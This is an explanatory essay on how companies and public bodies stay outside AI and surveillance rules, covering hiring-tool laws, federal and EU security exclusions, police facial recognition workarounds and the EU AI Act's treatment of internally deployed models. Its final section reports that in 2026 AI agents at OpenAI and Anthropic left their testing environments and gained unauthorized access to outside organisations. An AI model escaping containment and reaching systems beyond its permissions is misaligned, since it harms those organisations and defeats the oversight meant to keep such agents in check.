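Workday makes human resources software that more than half of the Fortune 500 use. The Record obtained a confidential draft of the company's model bill, which it describes in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The draft covered only tools developed and marketed, or "specifically modified", to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". Bills in at least six states contained nearly the same line. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois, two of the states with similar bills. CWA, a union that opposes these bills, counted Workday-backed model bills in at least eleven states by April 2026 in its guide *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026).

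Critics told The Record that without independent audits, no company would admit that software controlled its hiring. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the wording "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed human remains in control and accountable.

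Another weakness in the draft's wording is that coverage depends on how the vendor designed and sold the tool. A product sold as "decision support" might stay outside the law even if an employer used it to reject everyone with a low score. Colorado's new act and California's rules avoid this problem because their coverage depends on how the employer uses the output.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers a tool if the employer relies only on its score, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The table applies three of the tests to an employer whose software scores job applicants from 0 to 100.

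| What the employer does | Colorado from 2027 | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below 60 automatically | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Has a manager approve each result without reading the application | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Has a trained recruiter read each application and decide, with the score as the heaviest factor | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
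| Has the same recruiter decide, with the score as one of four equal factors | Covered if the score affects the outcome | Not covered | Not covered |

The last two rows may involve the same recruiter and the same software. The New York employer can avoid being covered by the law by changing how much weight it gives the score, and outsiders cannot see that weight.

### Local Law 144 in practice

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must have an independent auditor test its tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and notify applicants. The law places these duties on employers and employment agencies. It places no duties on vendors, even though most employers lease their tools from them.

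In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured how often employers published the required information. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for it as job applicants might, spending up to thirty minutes on each employer. The random sample of 391 employers came mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

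These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or may have decided that its use falls outside the definition. It may also have sent notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. The sample also provides little information about employers that mainly hire people without degrees.

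Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. That is lawful avoidance, and it may be what the city wanted. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Wright and colleagues found 386 published ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had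 paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

An employer with a poor result has a strong reason to keep it private. A published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more than the law's fines, which are at most $547,500 a year for a continuing violation. This pattern is consistent with selective publication but does not prove it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called this enforcement "ineffective". According to the compliance blog RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one.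 These were only possible violations because the auditors faced much the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the responsible city department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better handling of complaints and more proactive checks would help catch employers that ignore the law. But these changes would not alter the definition that lets an employer decide how much weight its tool has, and the city does not appear to have amended it since the audit.

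### Telling a real reviewer from a nominal one

Excluding decisions with real human review can be good policy. A recruiter who reads the application may notice that the software misread a foreign degree or penalized a gap for medical treatment. An exclusion that spares employers paperwork gives them a reason to hire such recruiters. Wright and colleagues accept that the exclusion in Local Law 144 may encourage employers to rely less on automated tools.

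But an employer can get the same benefit from a reviewer who changes nothing. Yew and colleagues call this adding a "human veneer" and warn that people tend to rely too much on AI advice. Wright and colleagues would prevent this by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. This would be easier to enforce, but an employer with careful reviewers would have the same duties as one with none. Colorado's new act is a compromise. It covers both kinds of employer if the score affects the outcome, and lets rejected applicants request human review.

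Colorado also defines a good reviewer in more detail than California does. Both states require training and the authority to change the decision. Colorado adds that the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, understand the output's limitations and main factors, and not "default to the system output". That last condition is the most important and the hardest to check, because a reviewer who always agrees with the software may be deferring to it or may think it is right.

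An employer's records can help show whether a person considered each applicant. Suppose software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reviews only the top 100. No person has considered the other 1,900, so California's exclusion should not apply to their rejection. If the employer claims that the recruiter reviewed all 2,000, the hours worked can be checked against that claim. Five minutes on each applicant would take about 167 hours. If the log shows six hours, the recruiter spent an average of about eleven seconds per applicant, which is too little time to read an application.

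The share of recommendations that a reviewer overturns is useful but ambiguous, since a low share could mean either that the reviewer defers to the software or that the software is accurate. A better check is to have the reviewer judge a sample of applications before seeing the scores, then compare those judgments with decisions made after seeing the scores. An auditor could also insert a few deliberately wrong scores into a test batch. A reviewer who accepts those scores is not providing the safeguard that justifies the exclusion.

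## Government departments, neighbouring agencies and private contractors

Many rules on government AI apply only to one department or to a defined class of agency, so a neighbouring agency can use the same software for the same purpose without being covered. A covered agency can sometimes ask that neighbour for the results. A public body may therefore avoid a rule without changing anything, whereas an employer has to change how it uses its software to fall outside Local Law 144.

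### Federal agencies and the Pentagon

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, and offer affected people a human review where appropriate. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights, job or safety, even if a person oversees the decision. OMB presumes that software for identifying criminal suspects is high-impact.

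The memorandum takes its definition of an agency from a federal statute. The definition includes executive and military departments, government corporations and independent regulators. It leaves out the Federal Election Commission; the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress; the local governments of Washington, D.C., and the US territories; and government-owned facilities that contractors run, such as weapons laboratories. It also doesn't cover state and city police, because they aren't part of the federal executive branch.

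National security work is exempt to varying degrees. The memorandum does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, which roughly means a computer system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules and from publishing an inventory of their AI uses. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory but must follow the high-impact rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes basic and applied research from the inventories that agencies must file, but otherwise tells agencies to include a use when in doubt.

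The rules can cover one part of an organization and not another. The FBI's criminal investigators must follow the high-impact rules when they identify a suspect with face-matching software, but the FBI's intelligence branch could run the same software without following them because it belongs to the intelligence community.

A covered agency can also waive a high-impact rule if its chief AI officer finds that following the rule would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and normally publish a summary. A body outside the definition doesn't need a waiver, so it has none to report.

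The memorandum covers AI that others develop, use or acquire "on behalf of" an agency, so an agency that hires a contractor is still subject to it. The phrase also limits the exclusion for contractor-run laboratories. A system that such a laboratory builds for the Department of Energy is probably covered, but software that the laboratory uses to manage its own staff probably is not.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them. The directive binds the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and "all other organizational entities within the DoD", but it has no force outside the department. The CIA is a separate agency, so the directive would not govern an armed drone that the CIA operated itself. It also does not bind a company that develops an autonomous weapon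 at its own expense until the department decides to buy or test the weapon. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), though Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes an update as pending.

### The EU exclusion and private contractors

The EU AI Act treats a public authority as a provider or deployer on the same terms as a company. Its security exclusion depends on a system's purpose. According to the provision as quoted by Verfassungsblog, the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. Under *Recital 24*, that entity may be public or private.

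A private contractor that makes targeting software only for armies therefore has no duties under the Act. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether an earlier draft would cover a company that developed a military system before any government had ordered it. The final Act appears not to cover such a company, since the exclusion requires a military purpose but no contract. By the same logic, a defence ministry is not automatically exempt. If it uses software to rank applicants for civilian office jobs, it is probably an ordinary deployer of a high-risk system.

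The word "exclusively" matters most to a contractor with several kinds of customer. Suppose a company sells one face-search system to an intelligence service and a police force. Policing is not an excluded purpose, so the company must meet a provider's duties for the system, although the intelligence service can use it without a deployer's duties. The company could avoid a provider's duties for what it sells to the intelligence service by making a separate version. If a police force later acquired and used that version, the Act would apply to it.

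| Rule | Whom it binds | Main security exclusion | Position of a private contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Federal executive agencies | National security systems, and intelligence agencies for the high-impact rules | Affected when it acts for an agency |
| Directive 3000.09 | The whole Defense Department | None within the department | Affected when the department develops, buys or uses its weapon |
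| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, public or private | Systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes | Bound directly, unless the purpose is excluded |

According to Verfassungsblog, national security, which is outside the Act, can be hard to separate from public security, which is inside it. A contractor that scans crowds for terrorism suspects could describe its work either way. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with earlier decisions of the Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that EU privacy law applied when governments ordered telephone companies to keep or hand over data for national security, because the companies themselves were processing it. Verfassungsblog considers it possible that a future ruling will bring the AI Act into line with that case law. Private contractors would then have the most to lose.

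The EU AI Act's *Article 2* separately protects member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state has "entrusted" with the work. Only a state can entrust a company with this work, so a contractor that relies on this provision needs a government to confirm its role.

### California's inventory of high-risk systems

A department can be covered by a rule and still decide that the rule doesn't apply to its software. *California AB 302* (2023) requires the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. A system is high-risk if it makes, or helps officials make, discretionary decisions with legal or comparably serious consequences. Examples include decisions about access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

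The definition of a state agency includes the California State University but excludes the University of California, the legislature, the courts and most boards. If campuses of both universities use the same program to watch students during exams, only California State University has to report it. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos, according to LAist, and they don't have to report it either. These exclusions look deliberate, since the courts and the legislature are separate branches of government and the state constitution gives the University of California unusual independence.

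In California's first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, 198 of the 204 bodies contacted replied, and none of them declared a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report*. CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* contrasts this result with the state's known use of algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and its earlier use of predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people.

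The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six systems in use:

- three in the prison and parole system, which assess prisoners' needs, predict rearrest, and recommend penalties for parole violations or release from parole;
- two at the California State University, which flag possible cheating in exams and AI-written essays;
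- one that scores unemployment claims for fraud.

Some high-risk AI systems were already in use when California reported none, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). One of the prison tools gives each person a risk score from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 bars them from certain community re-entry programmes. It is hard to see how a department that read the definition could leave that tool out.

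Six other agencies declared high-risk systems in the second survey and then withdrew them. Most said the system did not materially affect any individual or did not produce a simple output that assisted a decision. This reasoning is convincing for the transport department's traffic research and a stem cell institute's cybersecurity software. The Department of Rehabilitation's case is harder to assess. It withdrew its "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" system on the grounds that the system used only compilations of data, which the law excludes, and the published explanation is a single short paragraph.

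The Department of Technology agreed with all the withdrawals, but each agency makes the final decision about its own systems. The department interviewed only agencies that had declared something, so it would discuss a wrongly reported system but probably not follow up with an agency that wrongly reported none. One of the department's questions may also encourage narrow answers. It asks whether staff use an output for an immediate decision or as part of a more comprehensive review, although the statute covers any system that assists a decision. The unemployment fraud tool is on the list even though staff review all its output, so at least one agency read the statute broadly.

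The change from none to six shows that a count based on self-classification can be badly wrong, even when nearly every agency replies. It isn't evidence that departments had hidden their systems.

### Project NOLA in New Orleans

In 2022 the New Orleans city council allowed police to use facial recognition only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, not as a "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public. For each search, police had to send a still image to a state-run centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on any match. Police also had to report their searches to the council. Police records showed only one case since October 2022 in which this procedure had helped lead to an arrest, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

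Officers had a quicker alternative in Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde that has access to about 5,000 cameras across the city. From early 2023 it used more than 200 cameras with facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watch list that Lagarde controlled. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Post found that the cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests, but nobody can verify that figure because neither it nor the city keeps a public count. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council.

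The police department said it did not "own, rely on, manage, or condone" officers' use of the system. The city had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared an alert from Lagarde to a call from a resident who sees a crime from her window.

The comparison works for unsolicited tips, but officers had installed an app to receive the alerts, and some asked Lagarde for help. In 2024 a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde still images. Project NOLA used facial recognition to suggest a name, then added the suspect to its watch list, and an alert led to his arrest. A police sergeant told the Post that the detective had asked only for video, not the suspect's location.

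Using a private organization also made the searches harder to challenge in court. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, said Project NOLA did not have to disclose information about its matches, even information that could be critical evidence.

On 8 April 2025, two months after the Post began requesting records, police chief Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn off the automated alerts while she checked whether they were lawful. Project NOLA's staff continued to pass on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. According to Michigan Public (2025), Lagarde says he was open about the technology from the start, while the ACLU of Louisiana says the arrangement broke the ordinance.

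The council then considered an ordinance that would have made it legal for either the police or an outside operator to run live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the vote was put off. The council eventually declined to pass such a law, according to Stanley's *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026).

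Stanley works for the ACLU, which campaigns against police use of facial recognition, but his account relies on emails that a privacy researcher obtained through public records requests. The emails show that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025. Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026, which is plausible but unproven. When the researcher complained, the department replied that the officers' requests were not a "use" of facial recognition.

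That reading fits the ordinance poorly. The procedure the council approved also has officers send a photograph to someone else, who runs the software. If a request is not a use, the council's limits would not apply even to the searches it wrote them for.

### San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's facial recognition ban took effect in July 2019. In a letter to the city's legislators, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) disclosed that two officers had since made four requests for searches by outside agencies. Three went to a fusion center, where law enforcement agencies share intelligence, in May 2020 and June 2021. The fourth went to police in neighbouring Daly City in June 2021. None produced a match. One request concerned two separate crimes, which is probably why MacMillan (2024), in the Washington Post, counts at least five searches.

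The department held its first training on the ban in September 2020, which may help explain the earlier requests. The delay can't explain the June 2021 requests, because a bulletin in January 2021 had told all officers that they could not obtain facial recognition results from other organizations except in very narrow circumstances. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance and the department had not authorized them. The city imposed no penalty on the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. The advocacy group Secure Justice later sued, alleging that the practice was more widespread than the police admitted, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

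Austin's council banned facial recognition in June 2020. It also banned "information obtained" from the technology, to try to stop the city from using searches run by others. It allowed exceptions for imminent danger if the city manager approved. Police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, had access to Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of images taken from the internet. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six times to ask for a search. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. Some of the searches appeared to produce matches, and prosecutors charged at least two of the men identified. Austin's police department said that nobody had authorized the searches and began a review.

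In both cities the rule already covered searches by neighbouring agencies, as San Francisco's police conceded, so the officers' conduct was evasion rather than avoision. Better definitions alone would not have stopped it. The searches became known because San Francisco requires an annual report and because reporters obtained Austin's emails.

Other cities left a gap in their bans. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still use facial recognition results from outside sources. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that "another government entity" operates. The council knew about this gap when it passed the ban, because council member Ricky Burgess had pointed it out. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief believed that officers could use results from other agencies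 and businesses, but an ACLU lawyer argued that the ban allowed no such exception.

Outside agencies can use a city's technology by having an agency with access run searches for them. In May 2026, San Francisco police found that the regional fusion centre had searched the city's licence plate database 299 times in about a year for federal or out-of-state agencies. The department cut off the centre's access, according to *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026).

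### Binding an agency to results it requests or receives

A drafter can close most of these gaps by regulating the software's results as well as the software itself. The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" either facial recognition technology or information obtained from it. A department that receives such information unintentionally does not break the rule if it did not "request or solicit" the information and records the receipt in its annual report. The Municipal Code of Sebastopol, a small city north of San Francisco, has a similar exception. The table applies this approach to the ways police obtained matches in these cities.

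| How police get the match | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An officer emails a neighbouring force to ask for a search | Prohibited |
| An officer installs an app that sends alerts | Prohibited, because installing it solicits the alerts |
| An officer circulates a wanted notice, and a fusion center runs the photograph unasked | Allowed if logged, unless the notice was a disguised request |
| A neighbouring force sends a match on its own initiative | Allowed if logged |

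Wanted notices are the weakest point because an officer can use one to get a facial recognition search without mentioning a search. The fusion center serving San Francisco told The Markup that it runs one whenever it receives an identification request. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, told MacMillan that police commonly got searches this way, a claim the police department called an "outlandish conspiracy theory". A rule could treat a notice as a request for a search when the sender knows that the recipient will run one, or it could require notices to state that the city does not want a search.

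San Francisco also requires its legislators' approval for any "oral or written agreement" under which an outsider regularly gives a department data from surveillance technology. Such a rule would have made the lack of a formal contract in New Orleans much less important. A city can go further and regulate the outsider directly. Portland, Oregon, bans the police from using facial recognition and also bans private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

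San Francisco amended its prohibition to refer to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", so an officer could argue that a search on Daly City's software is lawful. That reading would leave the exception for unrequested results with little purpose, since those results are most likely to come from outsiders. The police department also accepts that the ban covers outside searches. Even so, a council copying the rule should leave the quoted words out.

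The main objection to such a rule is that it can obstruct legitimate cooperation. Mike Sena, who runs the fusion center, told The Markup that the worst thing he could do was "hold onto a potential match". Neighbouring forces routinely share evidence, and an officer may not know how a colleague elsewhere identified someone. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, who supports strict bans, acknowledged that police can struggle to track where their tips come from. A rule that punished officers for receiving any tainted lead might make them wary of accepting leads at all.

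The exception for unrequested results resolves much of this, because Sena could still send his match and the police could still act on it. But it does not help an officer who has a clear photograph of a violent suspect and knows the next town could search for him. In San Francisco's 2021 stabbing case, an officer recognized the suspect from a police alert after both outside searches had failed. Another suspect might stay free because nobody recognized him and the police could not ask for a search. Austin's exception for imminent danger would cover the most urgent of these cases, and an official outside the police department would decide when it applies.

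## Keeping a model in-house, calling it research, or keeping it out of the EU

A developer may also try to stay outside an AI rule by keeping its model off the market the rule covers. It can use the model only inside the company, treat the work as research, or run the model abroad and send only the results to the EU. Whether this works in Europe depends mainly on Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which defines the Act's scope. Lawyers disagree about how Article 2 applies to a model that nobody outside the company can buy or download, and the European Commission may soon have to take a position in a case involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

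### The link to the EU

Article 2(1) contains several grounds for coverage, and any one of them is enough:

- Point (a) covers a provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or puts an AI system into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based.
- Point (b) covers a deployer that is established or located in the EU.
- Point (c) covers a provider or deployer outside the EU if people in the EU use its AI system's output.

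Under point (a), the Act covers a system if its provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. But it covers a general-purpose model only if the provider places it on the market. This means supplying the model for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

The difference matters because the main duties for advanced AI apply to models. A coding agent that only the developer's engineers use is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so covering it as a system adds few duties. But if the Act also covers the model inside the agent, and that model has systemic risk, the developer has all the systemic-risk duties.

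### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model only inside the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often use internal versions that lack the usual safeguards and comply with any request. These versions may also be able to read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems.

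*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum written at Apollo Research, makes the fullest argument that the Act covers internal deployment. It notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and that other models may never be released. A company can have good reasons unrelated to the Act for keeping a model in-house. Kwon and Casper point out that some uses are too valuable or too risky to expose to outsiders, so a decision not to release a model is weak evidence of avoision.

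Pistillo offers four arguments for coverage, and they are not equally strong.

The best argument that the rules cover in-house systems relies on the words "own use" in the definition of putting a system into service. The definition doesn't require an outside customer, so a developer that gives its staff in Dublin an internal coding agent has supplied a system for its own use in the EU and has therefore put it into service.

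The argument about deployers also follows the text closely. The definition of a deployer does not depend on who built the system or whether it is for sale, so a foreign developer's office in the EU could be a deployer of the developer's internal system. But if the office is a separate subsidiary, the subsidiary is probably the deployer, and it has only a deployer's lighter duties.

Pistillo also argues that an internal system can be "placed on the market". The Act does not define "in the course of a commercial activity", so he relies on the EU's deforestation regulation, which extends the phrase to use in a trader's own business. On that basis, a developer that gives its EU staff a tool for their work has placed it on the market. Pistillo accepts that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. It would also remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting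 it into service.

The remaining argument is that output from a system outside the EU is used inside it. If a developer runs a research system in California and shares its findings with colleagues in Paris, their use of those findings satisfies the wording of point (c). But so would an employee in Paris reading meeting notes that an AI system wrote in California. A court would probably look for a limit, and the Act does not supply an obvious one.

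### When an internal model counts as "placed on the market"

These arguments mostly concern AI systems. Pistillo needs a further step to extend them to the duties on general-purpose models, and he takes it from Recital 97, one of the numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble that explain its articles.

Under Recital 97, a provider's model should count as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo reasons that a model is of little use inside a company until somebody connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system. The model is therefore covered too once staff start using that system in the EU.

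The next part of the recital makes this harder. Under it, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This supports a narrower reading, in which the model rules generally cover internal use only if one of those conditions fails. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Read together with the recital, that example covers only internal processes that are essential for supplying a product or service to third parties or that affect people's rights.

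The term "essential" is hard to apply. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based coding agent from Google DeepMind that has made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient. Google needs data centres to supply its services, so a regulator could call this work essential. Google could reply that it supplied the same services before AlphaEvolve existed. A developer that uses a model to help build its next commercial model could make the same reply, though less convincingly if the model does most of the development work.

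Recital 97 also favours covering the most advanced models. It states that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for harm. A regulator could read this as an exception to the carve-out for internal processes. A developer could answer that "relevant" covers only obligations that already apply for some other reason.

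A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot contradict it. Pistillo uses this principle to dismiss Recital 109, which suggests that anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research is exempt. But a developer could use the same principle against his own argument by saying that Recital 97 contradicts the articles. The articles define placing on the market as supply on the EU market, while the recital counts a model as placed on the market even if it never leaves the company.

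A further objection rests on Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market. AI developers use their internal models largely for research and development. If "used for research" covers models that researchers use as tools, a developer could keep such a model outside the definition for as long as it stayed in-house. If the phrase covers only models that researchers are still developing and studying, the exclusion ends once staff start using the model in their work. The second reading fits the word "prototyping" better, and Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities.

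Pistillo's strongest reply to all these objections is that they would produce an odd result for a law that adds duties as risk increases. If the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, a company might have duties for a simple tool that sorts invoices but none for a model that writes its successor's training code. This argument does not settle what the text means, but a court choosing between two possible meanings could give it weight.

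### The research exemptions

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) permanently exempts a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which somebody built it and put it into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model, but only until its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

A tool does not qualify for the research exemption in Article 2(6) just because researchers use it. Recital 25, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and exempts product-oriented research only until the system or model is in service or on the market. A model that helps both a company's scientists and its sales staff has more than one purpose. Speeding up the development of the company's next commercial model is arguably product-oriented,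 even if it is the only purpose a model was built for.

Because the Act does not define either kind of research, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, work counts as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work on new products or production processes belongs to a separate category, even if it is done in a pilot plant. By analogy, a small experiment on an isolated model would be scientific research, but an AI system that runs a large share of a company's development work would not.

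The analogy supports his general point, but it would be hard to turn into a test. The tonnage of a chemical is a rough measure of how many people it could reach. No similar quantity separates a laboratory experiment in AI from industrial use, since a harmless experiment may need thousands more chips than a dangerous one. A commercial laboratory would instead cite the preamble to EU data protection law, which calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes applied and privately funded work.

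Article 2(6) also leaves an opening because it exempts AI systems "or" AI models. A company might build a system solely for research around a general-purpose model that it also uses for other things. Pistillo considers it unclear whether the exemption would then cover the system, the model or both. The most sensible reading is that it covers only the system, because otherwise a company could exempt its main model by building a single research tool around it.

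Article 2(8) is easier to interpret but perhaps easier to abuse. In Pistillo's view, it exempts work on a model only until internal deployment begins, so a developer could prolong the exemption by describing ordinary use as testing. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a short online guide to the Act, would help such a developer because it describes research and prototyping as exempt until a system or model is "released on the market", which never happens to a model kept in-house. But the guide omits the article's words "or put into service", and the article prevails over the guide.

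Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, discusses a hospital that runs a system in "silent mode", where the system processes live patient data but nobody sees the results. This may count as real-world testing of the system's intended purpose, and so fall within the Act. A purely technical check, such as whether the software runs on the hospital's computers, may still be development.

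### One laboratory, five uses

Linden, a hypothetical American developer with an office in Dublin, has trained but not released a model large enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk. The table shows whether Linden has a provider's duties for the model under Pistillo's reading and under the narrower reading of Recital 97.

| What Linden does with the model | Pistillo's reading | Narrower reading |
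|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Dublin use it to write code for a chatbot that Linden sells in the EU | Covered | Covered if the work is essential to the chatbot |
| Managers in Dublin use it to decide whom to promote | Covered | Covered, because it affects employees' rights |
| Staff in Dublin use it to summarize meetings | Covered | Not covered |
| Only staff in San Francisco use it, and its results stay there | Not covered | Not covered |
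| Linden tests it before any staff start to use it | Not covered | Not covered |

If a court gave full weight to the recital's sentence on systemic risk, the narrower reading would probably also cover the meeting summaries.

The case of the San Francisco staff is the most important, because all the readings lead to the same result. Linden has not placed the model on the EU market or supplied it for use in the EU, and no EU staff use it or its results. An American developer can therefore avoid much of the dispute about internal deployment by limiting its most capable model to staff outside the EU. The legislature may have intended this, since the Act concerns products and people in the EU. However, if the model escaped human control or helped somebody build a weapon, the harm might spread beyond California.

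Linden might also use the model to develop another one that it sells in Spain. The rules cover the released model as usual, and its provider must assess its risks. To cover the internal model too, a regulator would have to argue that the training code the internal model wrote is "output" that people in Spain use. A literal reading allows that, but it extends the term well beyond a recommendation or decision that a person receives.

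### Internal use under American laws

California's SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty because it expressly mentions internal use. A developer that meets the law's compute and revenue tests must assess and manage catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. It must also review its safeguards before deciding to use such a model "extensively" inside the company. If Linden were large enough and kept its model in-house, it would not have to publish the transparency report due at release, but it would still need a safety framework and would still have to send the state summaries of the risk from internal use.

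Kwon and Casper compared SB 53 with the EU rules, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. One of the three gaps they found is uncertainty about scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave terms such as "extensively" undefined, so a developer could let a few hundred engineers use a model every day and still argue that this is not extensive use. The problem is larger in the federal proposal, which the government could enforce only after a company releases a system externally.

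Assessing models at fixed points in time leaves another gap. A public model usually has versions and release dates, partly because customers need it to stay stable. A company can retrain an internal model every week or connect it to new tools without releasing a new version. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of internal use every quarter, but neither specifies which changes call for a new disclosure between reports. In the EU, the provider of a model with systemic risk must reassess it after a material change, but largely decides for itself which changes are material.

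The last gap is a lack of information. Users, researchers and competitors can all find faults in a released model, but regulators know mostly what the company tells them about a model kept in-house. The federal proposal would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask. California receives summaries of risk without the test results behind them, and has no independent way to check them. It does protect whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of evidence that contradicts a company's account. Illinois has since gone further by requiring outside audits of large developers from 2028.

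A rule that clearly covers internal use can therefore still fail if nobody outside the company can tell when a duty has arisen. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors at the plants, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial results before selling a drug.

### The Commission's inquiries of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and gained unauthorized access to outside organizations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The European Commission was in talks with both companies by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The next day it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It first used that power later that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about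 security and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported.

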